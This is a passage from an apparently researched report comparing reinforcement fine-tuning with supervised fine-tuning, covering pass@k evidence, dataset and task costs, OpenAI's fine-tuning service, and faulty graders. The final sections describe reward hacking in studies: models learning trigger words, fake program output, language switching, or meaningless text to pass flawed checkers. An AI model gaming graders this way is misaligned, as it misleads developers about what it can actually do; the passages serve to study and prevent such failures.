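Yue and colleagues (2025) found this kind of pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises their finding as RFT often raising pass@1 but not raising pass@k for large k, and sometimes lowering it. On this view, RFT mostly shifts probability towards solutions the model could already produce. Fu and Liu found something similar on long SCAN sequences, where RFT beat SFT on a single answer but was level with it after ten.

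*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RFT, when it always chose the most probable token, but solved afterwards. The starting model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. These problems were not hard for it, though, since its average success rate on a single sampled attempt was already 23.5%.

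Allowing a very large number of attempts (k) also causes problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would hit the right one in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a new ability as solving a problem that the starting model could not solve with any number of attempts. Almost nothing would meet that definition if it were taken literally, because a language model gives every possible token some probability, however small. A claim about new abilities therefore only makes sense for a stated number of attempts.

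### Claims of new abilities

Several later papers report that RFT can do more than make existing solutions more frequent. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed questions that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during RFT, both on a separate benchmark and among questions like the training ones. But more questions stopped being solvable, so the overall pass@256 did not show the gain. When the researchers restricted the updates to the hardest group of questions, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the starting model's.

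Some of this movement would occur without training. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a question fails all 256 attempts 60% of the time, so another 256 attempts would solve 40% of such questions. The overall rise in pass@256 after training on the hardest questions is better evidence, because it isn't measured only on questions the model failed earlier.

*KARL* (2026) reports on an agent that searches for information over many steps. After three rounds of RFT, its best score in two attempts was higher than the starting model's best in sixteen. The paper takes this as proof that the agent solves problems the starting model cannot, but the averages alone don't prove it. For example, a starting model that solved every question 5% of the time would reach 56% in sixteen attempts, and a trained model that solved the same questions 40% of the time would reach 64% in two. The paper also found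 prompts that went from no successes in sixteen attempts to some, but sixteen is few attempts for ruling out an ability.

Longer training can also help. In one run described in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, the model at first mainly learned the answer format from RFT. Another 2,000 steps raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% on a measure that ignores format errors.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. In its controlled experiments, RFT raised pass@128 only if pretraining had not already covered the task thoroughly and the training questions were at the edge of what the model could do. Yue and colleagues tested standard mathematics and coding, which pretraining covers heavily, so the first condition may not have been met. The second condition follows from GRPO's need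 for groups with mixed results. It is also consistent with Ma and Anand's experiment, in which GRPO made no progress after SFT on one-step examples alone.

### When a stronger model can supply the answers

According to the review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers who doubt that RFT adds new abilities found that distillation from a stronger model does raise pass@k.

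*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, one trained directly with RFT and the other with SFT on answers from the DeepSeek-R1 model. The SFT version did better. A developer with access to a much stronger model should therefore usually try SFT on its answers before starting a large RFT run on a small model.

The comparison leaves out the resources used to create the teacher, which had itself gone through RFT. A developer whose model is already the strongest available also has no stronger teacher to distil from. The result depends on the quality of the teacher and the length of SFT. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, SFT only matched RFT on competition mathematics in Huan and colleagues' experiment, while Ren and colleagues' longer SFT scored well above both. Training on answers the model didn't generate itself also carries the greater risk of forgetting that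 Shenfeld and colleagues measured, which reasoning scores alone would not show.

### School mathematics with changed numbers

A contaminated test can still be useful if someone changes the questions. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo 2, a model family whose public training data made it possible to check which questions the models had seen. It compared the SFT versions with the finished Instruct versions on the test questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on GSM-Symbolic, which has similar problems with different names and numbers. The table gives the percentage of questions solved.

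| Model | GSM8K, one attempt | Changed numbers, one attempt | GSM8K, eight attempts | Changed numbers, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, SFT | 17.8 | 15.7 | 69.1 | 62.8 |
| 7B, RFT | 74.3 | 65.7 | 94.3 | 89.3 |
| 13B, SFT | 64.9 | 59.5 | 95.2 | 91.5 |
| 13B, RFT | 81.0 | 76.5 | 95.4 | 93.4 |
| 32B, SFT | 75.6 | 67.1 | 96.3 | 93.4 |
| 32B, RFT | 87.6 | 83.4 | 96.5 | 95.4 |

At 32 billion parameters, changing the numbers in the questions lowered accuracy by 8.4 points for the SFT model and 4.3 for the RFT model. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that SFT is more sensitive to such changes. The evidence is weaker than the two drops make it look, because the RFT model made half as many errors to begin with and the error rate rose by about a third in both models, from 24.4% to 32.9% after SFT and from 12.4% to 16.6% after RFT. At 7 billion parameters, RFT lost more than SFT, 8.5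 points compared with 2.0. RFT did score higher on the changed questions at every size, which is probably what matters most to a user.

RFT's lead over SFT on ordinary GSM8K questions shrank from 56 points in the smallest model to 12 in the largest. With eight attempts, the two 32B models were almost level. Ye and colleagues conclude that RFT builds real reasoning ability in small models but only makes large ones more reliable. The pass@k results fit the claim about large models. The claim about small models is doubtful, because the small SFT model was still improving quickly between four attempts (49.8%) and eight (69.1%), and might have caught up if given more. Unreadable replies may also have lowered its single-attempt score of 17.8%, since the prompt required the answer on a final line in a fixed format.

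The comparison also measures the combined effect of two later training stages, because OLMo 2-Instruct is the SFT model trained further on pairs of better and worse answers and then with RFT.

On coding tasks, those stages added almost nothing. On HumanEval, the 32B model solved 53.4% of problems in one attempt after SFT and 54.3% after RFT, a difference of about one problem. On MBPP, a larger set of short programming tasks, it solved 39.8% after SFT and 38.1% after RFT. With eight attempts per problem, the SFT model scored higher on both benchmarks. Ye and colleagues suggest that RFT helps most when the reward closely matches the task, and that their rewards matched mathematics better than code.

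## What each method costs: demonstrations, graders and computing

SFT on a stronger model's answers is often the better choice for a small model, but SFT needs example answers to train on. Experts can write them, or a teacher model can generate them and a grader or reviewer can discard the bad ones. Training on them then takes little computing. For RFT, the developer has to supply a reference answer or a test for each prompt, check and repair the grader, and provide the computing to generate many rollouts per prompt. Both methods need prompts and a separate set of test questions.

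### A thousand solutions, or one question

OpenAI's guide to RFT advises developers to start with several dozen to a few hundred examples and check that the method helps before collecting more. Research on both methods suggests that small datasets can be quite effective.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 examples for SFT. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini write a chain of thought and an answer for each. They dropped faulty questions and any that either of two Qwen models could already solve. They chose the final 1,000 from the rest, covering 50 subject areas and favouring questions with long solutions. SFT on this set raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on AIME24 from 26.7% to 50.0%, and took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors, or about 7 GPU-hours. With training on the whole pool, which took 394 GPU-hours, the model scored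 53.3%, one more problem out of 30. With a random 1,000 from the same pool, it scored 36.7%, four problems fewer than with the selected set.

The language model used as a grader marked only 53.6% of the selected solutions as correct. A developer with a good teacher model may therefore not need to remove every wrong answer. This is consistent with what Hou and colleagues and Tian and colleagues found about training on wrong answers.

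*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reached 57.1% on AIME24 with the same starting model and 817 examples. SFT on the best-explained solutions to 500 of the problems scored about 15 points higher on AIME24 than SFT on the worst. The starting model made a bigger difference. Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size pretrained on less and poorer mathematics, scored only 10.0% after SFT on the same 817 examples. Both teams think that the model already has the necessary knowledge and that a few good demonstrations teach it to reason at length.

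The size of the final dataset is a poor measure of the work needed to build it. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,000 Gemini solutions and kept 1,000. The LIMO team started from tens of millions of problems and removed those that a 7-billion-parameter model could solve in a few attempts, then those that much stronger models solved too often. If the smaller model wrote one 1,000-token answer to each of 10 million problems, it would generate 10 billion tokens. The final 817 examples contain at most 13 million. After the filtering, the whole LIMO team studied the remaining solutions to work out what made a solution good.

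More data still helps. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model, trained with SFT on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6% on AIME24 in the comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues.

RFT can work with even fewer examples. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on a single question. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached with a set of 1,209 questions that included this one. Another question, about the wind speed needed to put a certain pressure on a sail, worked almost as well, even though its reference answer was 12.8 and the correct value is 12.7.

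Training on one question instead of 1,209 saved very little money, since it avoided only 1,208 short answers and used more computing. Wang and colleagues first trained the model on all 1,209 questions for 500 steps to rank them, although the ranking mattered little, since the last-ranked question still brought the model to 72.2%. Each step of the one-question run used 1,024 rollouts (128 copies of the question with eight rollouts each), and the best result came after 2,000 steps, or about two million rollouts. The run on all 1,209 questions used the same number of rollouts per step and peaked at step 1,560.

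Much of the gain also had little to do with the question. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward and kept only a term that encourages varied output, the model still reached 63.4%. It reached 64.4% when they stored a wrong answer, 929725, for the sail question. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the improvement, with one question or with 1,209, to the model learning the answer format. Shao and colleagues found the same effect in Qwen with random rewards. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one question added only 1.5 points to the average of six mathematics tests. On a small model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, one question added 6.9 points and the full set added 11.7, so the extra questions helped that model.

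*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the idea to other subjects. It reports that training on a single synthetic question combining several sciences improved reasoning more than training on any single existing question or on larger datasets. Designing such a question takes skill and effort, so counting examples again understates the work involved.

### Why counting examples misleads

An SFT example is a complete solution, while an RFT example can be a question with a two-digit answer. The short answer takes less work to prepare because the model has to write the solution itself, many times. Interconnects' *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses* says that SFT usually makes one or two passes through the data, while RFT makes hundreds or thousands of passes over a few examples. Hou and colleagues generated 138,264 rollouts from 17,391 questions in a single pass.

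A score also carries much less information than a written answer. If the model passes with probability p, the average information in one pass/fail score, in bits, is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail grade carries 1 bit on average when the model's chance of passing, p, is 0.5, but only 0.14 bits when p is 0.02. In a demonstration, every token carries information equal to its SFT loss converted to bits. A 5,000-token solution averaging 0.3 bits per token would carry 1,500 bits. The grades for 64 rollouts of the same length, on a question the model solves 2% of the time, would carry about 9 bits in total, and the model would have to generate 320,000 tokens to get them.

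The gap widens as tasks get longer. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord considers tasks that take more than a million tokens per attempt, where a pass/fail score gives less than one bit per million tokens. Ord estimates that RL gains something like a millionth as much information as pretraining from the same amount of computing. The essay *Bits per sample* calculates the information gained per unit of computing by multiplying the number of samples by the number of bits in each. Both are low for RFT, because each sample is a whole rollout and, for most of training, each score carries well under one bit.

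RFT works better than these figures alone would suggest. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from this puzzle. Its author at first agreed with Ord's reasoning but could not reconcile it with the continuing success of RL on language models. Part of the explanation is probably that some bits are more useful than others. Many of the 1,500 bits in a written solution concern style, such as whether a Fibonacci function uses recursion or a loop, whereas the score records only whether the answer passed. A few bits may also be enough if training only has to make an existing behaviour more likely. Teaching the model a thousand new facts would take far more bits, and a demonstration can state those facts directly.

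### What laboratories pay for tasks

Questions with known answers are cheap in mathematics, but tasks in other fields can be expensive. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in early 2026, questioned 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build tasks for those laboratories. A task here is a prompt and its grader. Many tasks also need an environment for the model to act in, such as a code repository or a copy of a website.

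| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | Mostly $200 to $2,000; rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A contract | $300,000 to $500,000 in some cases; often over $1 million a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

The website figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and the others come from the interviews. The interview figures are the recollections of a small group, many of whom sell tasks, but a researcher at a younger laboratory gave the same range for a single task as the sellers. One website copy can serve hundreds of tasks, so its price matters less. A $20,000 copy used for 200 tasks costs $100 per task.

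Much of the difficulty is in quality control. One founder said that finding experts is not that hard but managing them is. For example, someone has to check that contractors do the work themselves rather than hand it to a language model. Graders rarely work the first time, and another founder described many rounds of checking for reward hacking. If the model never passes a task, a second expert may have to solve it without seeing the solution, to show that it is possible. Several interviewees wanted the model to pass at least 2% to 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 rollouts. Tasks also become less useful as the model improves, and one person suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

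These requirements help explain why some laboratories prefer SFT. It is more practical when good attempts at a task are easy to get but a reliable grader or enough variation between attempts is hard to get. One interviewee said the use of SFT had grown, especially for tool calls. A founder said laboratories behind the leaders lean towards SFT because large-scale RL is hard to set up, whereas anyone can add examples to an SFT dataset. The same environment can serve both methods, because successful attempts from RFT can be used as demonstrations for SFT.

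### The computing for one task

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that laboratories should pay more for each task, because the computing that goes into it costs so much. They run Mechanize, a company that builds and sells such tasks, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Their estimate multiplies 64 rollouts by 500,000 tokens each and a price of $15 per million tokens, then assumes that a laboratory uses the task five times in research and production:

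$$64 \times 500{,}000 \times \frac{15}{1{,}000{,}000} = 480 \text{ dollars per run}, \qquad 5 \times 480 = 2{,}400 \text{ dollars}$$

The figure of 500,000 tokens per attempt was a forecast. When they published the estimate in August 2025, their most advanced tasks took about 100,000 tokens per attempt, and they expected a fivefold increase within a year. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, a run costs $96 and five runs cost $480. Barber and Denain quote the $2,400, which depends on the forecast, as if laboratories were already spending it.

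The $15 price is what customers paid for output from Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Erdil and colleagues use it because a laboratory could sell the same computing to customers. The laboratory itself spends less on generation, because the price normally includes a profit margin. But the estimate leaves out the cost of updating the model, and by Chu and colleagues' count, training on a token takes three times as many operations as generating one.

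The choice of model changes the cost even more. In its September 2026 price list, OpenAI charges $0.50 per million output tokens for gpt-6-luna (its cheapest GPT-6 model), $10 for gpt-6-sol and $50 for gpt-6-astra. At those prices, one run of 32 million output tokens would cost $16, $320 or $1,600.

Erdil and colleagues say that spending only $100 on a task would make little sense if its computing costs $2,400. A bad task wastes more money when computing is expensive, but this doesn't show that more expensive tasks are better. The argument is also much weaker for short tasks. With rollouts of 3,000 tokens, typical of simple mathematics, their formula gives a computing cost of about $14 for all five runs. An old competition question with a known answer may then be good enough.

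Large laboratories still spend far more on computing than on tasks. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year. They also cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research and development computing in 2026.

### A budget for 500 tasks

Which method is cheaper depends mostly on who can answer the questions and how hard the answers are to check. The budget below covers 500 tasks whose prompts the developer already has. It assumes an expert costs $100 an hour, which is a round number for illustration, not a market rate.

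The budget assumes that each answer, from a teacher model or in a rollout, has 5,000 tokens and costs $10 per million tokens, the price of gpt-6-sol. RFT goes through the tasks five times with 64 rollouts per task each time, for a total of 160,000 rollouts and 800 million tokens, or $8,000. Testing and repairing the grader takes 20 hours of expert time, or $2,000. Judging by the *s1* run, SFT training on 500 examples would take only three or four GPU-hours, so the budget leaves it out.

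- **A teacher model exists.** The teacher writes eight answers to each prompt for about $200 in total. An expert spends six minutes per task confirming a short reference answer, which costs $5,000. SFT uses the references to filter the teacher's answers, and RFT uses them for the reward.
- **Only experts can answer.** An expert needs 90 minutes to solve a task and another 30 to write out the reasoning. SFT needs both, while RFT needs only the final answer.
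- **Answers are easy to check but hard to write.** The tasks are staff timetables. An expert needs four hours to draw one up, but a single program can check all 500 against the rules, and it takes 40 hours to write.

| | Teacher model exists | Only experts can answer | Easy to check, hard to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT: complete answers | $5,200 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| RFT: reference answers or checking program | $5,000 | $75,000 | $4,000 |
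| RFT: testing the grader | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| RFT: rollouts | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| RFT: total | $15,000 | $85,000 | $14,000 |

With a teacher model, SFT costs about a third as much as RFT. A developer willing to accept some wrong answers, as Muennighoff and colleagues did, could skip the references and pay only $200. This works only if the teacher's chain of thought is visible or the teacher can explain its answers well.

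When only experts can answer, RFT saves the half hour an expert would spend writing each demonstration, but the expert still has to spend an hour and a half solving the task. RFT is also riskier, because the rollouts are wasted if the model never solves these tasks. A developer could combine the methods by buying full demonstrations for 100 tasks ($20,000) and reference answers for the other 400 ($60,000), then running SFT first and RFT afterwards. Grader testing and a smaller number of rollouts bring the total to $88,400.

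RFT is about 14 times cheaper in the timetable case, but only because one program checks every timetable. If each task needed its own grader, at the $200 to $2,000 that Barber and Denain report, 500 tasks would cost between $100,000 and $1 million. The checking program would also make SFT cheap, so the large saving comes from having the program, whichever method uses it. For SFT, the developer could sample timetables from the model, keep the valid ones and train on them, repeating the process as Chen and colleagues did successfully.

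Longer rollouts could make RFT more expensive than SFT in all three cases. At 500,000 tokens each, they would cost $800,000, more than any other item in the table. The budget compares only costs, and the same 500 tasks may not produce equally good models under both methods.

### OpenAI's fine-tuning service

For companies without their own training systems, the best-known way to buy RFT was a service from OpenAI that lasted less than two years. OpenAI announced it as a research programme on 6 December 2024 and recommended it for tasks in fields such as law, healthcare and finance where a grader can easily compare an answer with the correct one. OpenAI promised expert models from "very little training data" and a public launch in the first quarter of 2025, according to the announcement reproduced in TechRadar's *OpenAI's new AI Reinforcement Fine-Tuning could transform how scientists use its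 models*.

The public version came later, on o4-mini, a reasoning model dated 16 April 2025. According to VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini*, it was open to verified organisations, and early customers reported gains. SafetyKit, for example, used it for content moderation and raised its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, from 86% to 90%. Published success stories don't show how often the method failed.

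OpenAI priced SFT by the number of tokens in the dataset, so a customer could work out the price in advance. RFT cost $100 per hour of training, according to OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*, and the number of hours depended on how long the model reasoned and how quickly the grader ran. A reasoning model used as a grader could take ten times as long as an ordinary one, and customers also paid for its tokens. In the guide's example, a job takes six hours, of which four count as training, and costs $400. At the rate assumed in the budget above, $400 buys four hours of an expert's time, so preparing the data and the grader could easily cost a small customer more than the training.

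VentureBeat also reported a 50% discount for customers who shared their training data. In the September 2026 price list, the discount applies to using the finished model, with output at $8 instead of $16 per million tokens. Training costs $100 an hour with or without data sharing.

OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning platform, for both SFT and RFT, on 7 May 2026. From that day, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could not start. On 2 July it shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs from everyone else. RFT has an earlier end date, because OpenAI's *Deprecations* set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini, the only model the service could train with RFT, and for all its fine-tuned versions.

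SFT customers face a similar problem. OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 and its fine-tuned versions on 14 January 2027, according to its November 2026 list. A company that fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day can use the resulting model for little more than a week. It will still have its demonstrations and graders, but it will have to pay for training again elsewhere.

In *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, Sawers (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation to customers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, prompting is cheaper and faster, and fewer uses require fine-tuning. These reasons apply best to customers who used SFT to teach a format or style. They don't cover RFT on hard tasks with a reliable grader, which was what OpenAI had recommended it for.

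Sawers's article appeared on the blog of Tessl, which sells tools for guiding coding agents without retraining them, and it leans towards that approach. But it also quotes Laurie Voss of the software company Arize, who says that a few companies, such as the coding-tool makers Cursor and Cognition, train models more than ever and run continuous reinforcement learning with their own specialists and processors. According to Voss, most others now leave the model unchanged and improve the prompts, tools and tests around it.

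Companies that still want to fine-tune have other options. Sawers lists Google's Gemini models through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock, but doesn't say whether either service includes RFT. Microsoft extended training on OpenAI's gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini for customers who already used them (*Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, 2026). Companies can also still train open models with either method. They need their own or rented processors, and for RFT they also need software to run rollouts and graders, but no provider can retire the trained model.

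## Unit tests and answer checkers as graders: wrong passes, wrong failures and gaming

A company that runs its own RFT depends on a grader, which can reward a bad answer (a wrong pass) or reject a good one (a wrong failure). Demonstrations contain mistakes too, but they sit in a fixed dataset that a developer can read before SFT begins. A grader's mistakes depend on what the model writes, so new ones can appear during training.

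### Random errors and loopholes

Suppose a grader passes 5% of wrong answers and fails 20% of correct ones, purely at random. If a strategy (any habit of answering) is correct with probability a, its average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = 0.80\,a + 0.05\,(1-a) = 0.05 + 0.75\,a$$

A strategy that is right 60% of the time earns an average reward of 0.50, and one that is right 40% of the time earns 0.35. The 15-point gap in reward is smaller than the 20-point gap in accuracy, but training still favours the more accurate strategy because it earns more.

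Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty graders, give the general form. If ρ⁺ is the rate of wrong passes and ρ⁻ the rate of wrong failures,

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \rho^{+} + J\,a, \qquad J = 1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}$$

When J is positive, more accurate strategies earn more. At zero the grades carry no information, and below zero they favour wrong answers. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the constant ρ⁺ drops out and J scales what the model can learn. (Dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor.)

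Random wrong passes do the most damage on hard questions. If a grader passes 80% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, a model that is right half the time gets 400 correct passes and 25 wrong ones from 1,000 rollouts. A model that is right 2% of the time gets 16 correct passes and 49 wrong ones, so three quarters of the rewarded answers are wrong. GRPO also gives rare passes its largest weights. Rejection sampling for SFT would keep the same wrong answers. In RFT the errors average out over enough rollouts, because any one correct answer is still 16 times as likely to pass as a wrong one.

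Grading errors caused by a loophole do not average out. A strategy that is never right but passes 90% of the time, because it exploits something the grader overlooks, earns 0.90. That is more than either strategy above, and more than the 0.80 earned by a strategy that is always right. Such a loophole can be hard to detect from the grader's overall error rate. If half of the model's answers are wrong and one rollout in 1,000 uses the loophole, the measured rate of wrong passes rises by less than a fifth of a percentage point.

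### Training with reversed grades

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied random grading errors by deliberately reversing test results. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, each with three unit tests, and evaluated it on 90 other problems with correct grading. Training with correct grades raised the average score, mainly the share of tests passed, from 0.487 to 0.890.

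Reversing every result in 20% of rollout groups lowered the score by less than one point, and reversing 30% lowered it by two points. Performance dropped substantially at 40%. The experiment is small, and the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points. The tolerance makes sense because reversing a group's results flips the sign of every advantage in it. If that happens to one group in five, the average update is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the correct one, so its direction is still correct.

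Errors in single rollouts did more harm than errors across whole groups. The best score was 0.864 with the grades of 10% of rollouts reversed, compared with 0.891 with 10% of whole groups reversed and 0.900 without errors. A likely reason is that when all eight attempts in a group fail, reversing one grade creates a single wrong pass with an advantage of +2.65, while reversing all eight makes every attempt pass and leaves the advantages at zero.

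Other experiments found similar tolerance of grading errors, with exceptions. In a study by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the grades for 40% of questions reversed, against 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B broke down with 30% reversed, although J was still 0.4. The Qwen result is weak evidence of tolerance because there are signs that Qwen models had seen MATH-500 in pretraining.

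*Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that grading errors mostly slow learning when J is positive, and that extra computing cannot compensate when J is zero or below. It also finds wrong passes more harmful than wrong failures. Gupta and Joshi report that, at J = 0.3, its coding model scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong failures and 14.6 when most were wrong passes, compared with 20.8 under correct grading.

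All these experiments drew their errors at random, but a wrong reference answer stays wrong every time the question comes up. Zhu and Kang, also in the review by Gupta and Joshi, replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model tended to give. The average score over five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

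Real graders also make systematic errors. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. They ran each judge only once, and the judges differed in both the number and kind of errors they made.

### Errors a model can learn to trigger

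In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added faults to a grader for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 to study patterned errors under controlled conditions. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which began at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with an accurate grader. The exact percentages in the table are from Gupta and Joshi, who report 85.6% for the matching run without faults.

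| Planted fault | What happened to true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, mostly with a similar final score |
| Fails correct answers that use a common formatting mark | Slower learning |
| Fails every answer written in English | Much slower learning |
| Passes answers close to the true value | Stalled below the normal level |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalled at 64.3% |
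| Passes any answer containing "python" | Fell to 0.6% |

The models learned to present their answers differently when the grader wrongly failed them. Under the grader that rejected English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept answering in English but inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both could then earn rewards for correct sums again. A model cannot adapt in this way if the grader rejects every answer in a subject, because no way of writing the answer earns a reward.

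With the grader that accepted nearby values, almost every wrong answer passed by about step 50. Accuracy stopped improving because these answers earned the same reward as correct ones.

The two keywords had such different effects because they brought different habits with them. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and then reasoned much as before, while models rewarded for "python" wrote something like a program and then made up its output, usually a wrong number. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a similar habit, but the outputs it makes up are often right.

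Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing a trigger would get from a correct grader:

$$C(t) = \frac{A^{*}_1 + A^{*}_2 + \dots + A^{*}_n}{n}$$

Here n is the number of answers containing trigger t, and the A* terms are their advantages under correct grading. In a group of eight with two correct answers, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. A trigger that appears in one correct and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of +0.58, while one that appears only in wrong answers has a conditional advantage of −0.58.

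Common triggers led to collapse when their value was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to disappear before doing harm, but rare ones with a positive value could spread along with the correct answers they appeared in.

A grader that makes fewer errors at the start can still lead to worse training. When the researchers accepted near misses on only one side of the true value, the grader initially passed fewer wrong answers than when they accepted near misses on both sides. But training went worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the one-sided reward pushed the model towards answers that were consistently too high or too low.

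### Mathematics checkers

Real answer checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 8,000 answers to questions from four training datasets and had GPT-4o judge whether each matched the reference. GPT-4o's judgements agreed closely with those of two human annotators on 1,000 answers. The researchers then ran three popular rule-based checkers on the answers of a strong reasoning model.

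More than 99% of the answers these checkers passed were correct. But the checkers also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest dataset. For example, a checker may not treat 0.5π and 90° as the same angle, or 3 hours and 180 minutes as the same length of time. On science questions, one of the checkers passed only 47% of correct answers. Stronger models had a larger share of their correct answers rejected, because they solved questions with complicated answers that can be written in many ways.

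A checker's settings can matter as much as the choice of checker. An audit cited by Gupta and Joshi tested four configurations of widely used checkers on reference answers rewritten in provably equivalent forms. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers, and spaces and punctuation caused most of the failures in one configuration.

A language model can recognise more of these equivalent forms. Huang and colleagues therefore kept the rules as the first check and used a small language model to check only the answers the rules rejected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO under each arrangement. The table gives the best average over six mathematics benchmarks.

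| Checker used in training | Average score | Did the model game it? |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | – |
| Rules only | 55.0 | No |
| Rules, then a general language model | 57.3 | No |
| Rules, then a language model fine-tuned for checking | 55.6 | Yes, after about 450 steps |

The general model added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. Fine-tuning it to check answers made it more accurate on the fixed test set, where it recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had missed, up from 49%. But the fine-tuned version was a worse grader in training. At around step 450, the rewards it gave rose sharply while GPT-4o's scores for the same answers fell steeply. The model being trained had learned to submit a single symbol or a long run of meaningless text, which often passed.

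Neither accuracy nor a direct test of weaknesses predicted which checker would fail during training. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of empty or misleading answer on each checker. The fine-tuned checker accepted 29.5% of answers made up of empty symbols, but the general model accepted 23.6% and did not fail during training. They suspect that the 7-billion-parameter model they were training was not capable enough to find this flaw. If so, the same checker could fail with a stronger model.

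They recommend checkers trained to give a verdict without reasoning first, because a misleading answer can derail written reasoning. One such checker, xVerify-3B-Ia, accepted at most 1.1% of the answers in the main kinds of attack, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. But a yes/no format does not guarantee this reliability. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, training against a yes/no judge collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly into empty answers.

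A model-based checker is worth the extra trouble mainly when the answers are complicated. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that using a strong model-based checker mattered much more when training on answers that are hard to check. For plain numbers, a well-configured rule-based checker is probably safer, since its errors are mostly wrong failures.

### Code that passes its tests and is still wrong

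Unit tests tend to make the opposite error, passing wrong programs, because they try only some of the possible inputs. According to Gupta and Joshi, giving HumanEval 80 times as many tests lowered measured pass rates by up to 19.3% to 28.9%. Longer test suites can also be wrong. In one audit of MBPP, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones were actually wrong.

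SWE-bench uses larger programs. It gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and grades the model's patch (a change to the code) by running the project's tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that some patches passed all the developers' tests and were still wrong, and that running only the test files changed alongside the original fix inflated results. Some bug reports were too vague to establish the right behaviour, a problem that no test can fix.

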